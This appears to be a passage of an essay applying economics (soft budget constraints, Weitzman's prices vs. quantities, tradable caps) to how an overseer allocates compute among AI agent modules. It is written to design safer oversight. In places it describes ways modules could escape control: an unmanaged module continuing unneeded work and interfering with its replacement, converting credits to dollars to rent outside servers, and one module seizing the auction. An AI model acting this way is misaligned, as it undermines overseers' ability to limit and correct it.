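A cap or budget does little if somebody raises it whenever a module uses it up. The economist János Kornai called this a *soft budget constraint*. In the economist Gérard Roland's account, quoted in Marginal Revolution's *Janos Kornai and the soft budget constraint* (2021), state-owned firms in socialist economies never shut down, even when they made losses. They therefore demanded more and more resources and barely responded to prices, which led to general shortages.

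An overseer can create the same problem through a series of reasonable decisions. Suppose an agent gets 50 hours of compute for a task whose result is worth 60 hours. After using all 50, it needs another 20 to finish. The overseer can't recover the first 50, so it compares 20 more hours with a result worth 60 and approves the extension. The task ends up using 70 hours, and the overseer would have refused it at the start if it had known this. Kornai, Maskin and Roland (2003), in *Understanding the Soft Budget Constraint*, compare this with other commitment problems, in which the best decision at the time undermines a rule that would have been better to keep.

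Language-model agents will often ask for extensions even when they are honest, because they tend to underestimate the tokens they need. If the overseer always agrees, a module has no reason to improve its forecasts or save compute when the price is high. If it never agrees, it will waste a lot of nearly finished work.

The overseer can allocate compute in stages that each produce something usable, so that refusing an extension wastes less work. It can also set aside a fixed reserve for overruns and deduct any extension from the module's next budget. Someone other than the person waiting for the result should approve extensions. Weitzman made the related point that an agency that can easily adjust a price has more flexibility but may also be more likely to give in to special interests.

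### Who should hold the power

In a 2023 article for Project Syndicate, the economist Daron Acemoglu argued that central planning would be dangerous even if AI could do the necessary calculations. His example is the famine that killed five million Ukrainians in the early 1930s. Stalin had enough information to allocate grain well, but he used it to take as much as possible from Ukraine. Better computation wouldn't have helped the victims, because Stalin had the wrong aim.

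The argument still applies to people who depend on the system, even though modules don't need protection from a planner as people do. A planner with a bad objective does more harm if it is better at planning. A market removes one place from which a faulty component could direct all the compute. But markets can hide centralisation. Acemoglu worries that most people may get their information from the same model, and a market whose bidders all run on one model has a similar weakness. He concludes that decentralisation is still desirable but now needs regulation to support it.

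Dispersed control also makes a system harder for a well-meaning overseer to correct. If no component can redirect all the compute, a corrupted planner can't do so, but the overseer may not be able to either. The overseer therefore needs its own controls outside the market, which concentrates some power again. It is safer to give the overseer strong power to stop or limit modules and only weak power to direct them, because in most systems someone who seized the power to stop modules would do less damage than someone who seized the power to direct them.

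Tomašev and colleagues are more optimistic about markets, arguing in *Distributional AGI Safety* that a system of many agents may be easier to govern than one highly capable AI because regulators can watch and restrict the dealings between agents instead of trying to align an opaque mind. This is persuasive for harms that require agents to trade or send messages, but less so for harm done by a single module or by modules that coordinate without communicating, as in Anthropic's pricing game.

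An overseer also has to decide how tightly to control each module. A *managed* module works within limits that its manager can change, and it can't effectively resist correction. An *unmanaged* one can pursue its objective by any means it has. Suppose a planner sends a module to find a data set and then no longer needs the data. A managed module stops, but an unmanaged one may keep searching and even interfere with whatever has replaced it. In a market, savings make a module less managed, because it can pay for compute to continue work that is no longer needed.

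Tight management has drawbacks too. A rule that blocks a few harmful methods may also block many useful ones, and frequent interruptions make a module less reliable for the others that depend on it. The alternative is to choose modules that are honest and accept correction, and give them more freedom. But past good behaviour doesn't prove that a module has those qualities, so it makes sense to extend its freedom gradually and keep the means to withdraw it.

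### Budgets and caps above, trade below

In *Virtual Agent Economies*, Tomašev and colleagues argue that markets are compatible with central oversight and that the two can work at different scales, so an overseer doesn't have to choose between a plan and a market for the whole system. They want markets to be *steerable*, meaning that people design the rules and incentives in advance to serve chosen goals. They also propose giving every user's agents the same starting budget, so that compute and data go to whoever needs them most rather than whoever is richest. They acknowledge that a more capable agent may still bid more effectively with the same budget.

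Inside an AI system, people could set the total compute, each module's budget and the caps, and let the modules trade within those limits. Weitzman describes a similar scheme for pollution, where a government fixes the total and firms trade the rights to pollute. He also suggests ration tickets that people can resell. Suppose modules 2 and 3 have a joint limit of 50 hours and the overseer gives each 25. If module 3 sells five hours to module 2, they reach the best split of 30 and 20, and the system gains 1.0 unit of value.

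Trade is safe only if an hour of compute carries about the same risk whichever module uses it. *Prices vs. Quantities vs. Tradable Quantities* finds that fixed limits can work better than tradable ones when the regulated goods are not perfect substitutes. An hour used by a module that summarises documents is a poor substitute for one used by a module that can change live websites. If the first module sold hours to the second, total hours would stay the same but the risk would increase. The overseer should therefore let modules trade within groups of similar risk and keep a fixed cap on each group's hours.

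An overseer also needs to be careful about letting modules save compute for later. Weitzman, in *Prices or Quantities Dominate Banking and Borrowing*, studied a simple model in which firms could save pollution permits or borrow against future ones. In every case, either a fixed price or a fixed quantity did better than saving and borrowing. *Prices vs. Quantities vs. Tradable Quantities* is more favourable to saving when pollution accumulates over time, since the date of each emission then matters less. This suggests that a module might be allowed to carry over compute hours if the risk depends on its monthly total, but not if the danger comes from a sudden burst. A cap on how much it can use in any one hour would let it save without allowing such a burst.

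The market also needs to be separated from the human economy. Tomašev and colleagues suggest giving agents their own currency so that a crash in their market is less likely to spread. It would also make internal limits harder to evade. If modules could exchange their credits for dollars, one that had reached its cap could rent a server elsewhere.

There is some evidence against adding prices at all. Weitzman noted that companies almost never allocate resources internally by setting prices and letting divisions maximise profit. He also noted that Ford and General Motors had tried the idea on a small scale and abandoned it. Google's later auctions are a partial counterexample, but modules with similar needs may gain too little from trade to justify the extra rules.

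A mixed design could limit the loss if one module gains control of the auction. In the running example, suppose people reserve 5 of the 100 hours for monitoring and shutdown, cap every module at 60 hours and let the modules trade the other 95. In normal use the modules get 47.5, 28.5 and 19 hours, and the reserve reduces the system's value by 5.1 units. If module 3 then gains control of the auction, it can take only 60 hours, which leaves 21.9 and 13.1 for the other two. The system loses 44 units of value compared with its best split, whereas it lost 136 when module 3 controlled an uncapped planner. This works only if the operating system enforces the caps and neither the auction nor the modules can change them. Lower caps would reduce the possible loss further, but with caps of 50, 30 and 20 the modules would have almost nothing left to trade, and the people setting the caps would be planning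 the allocation themselves.
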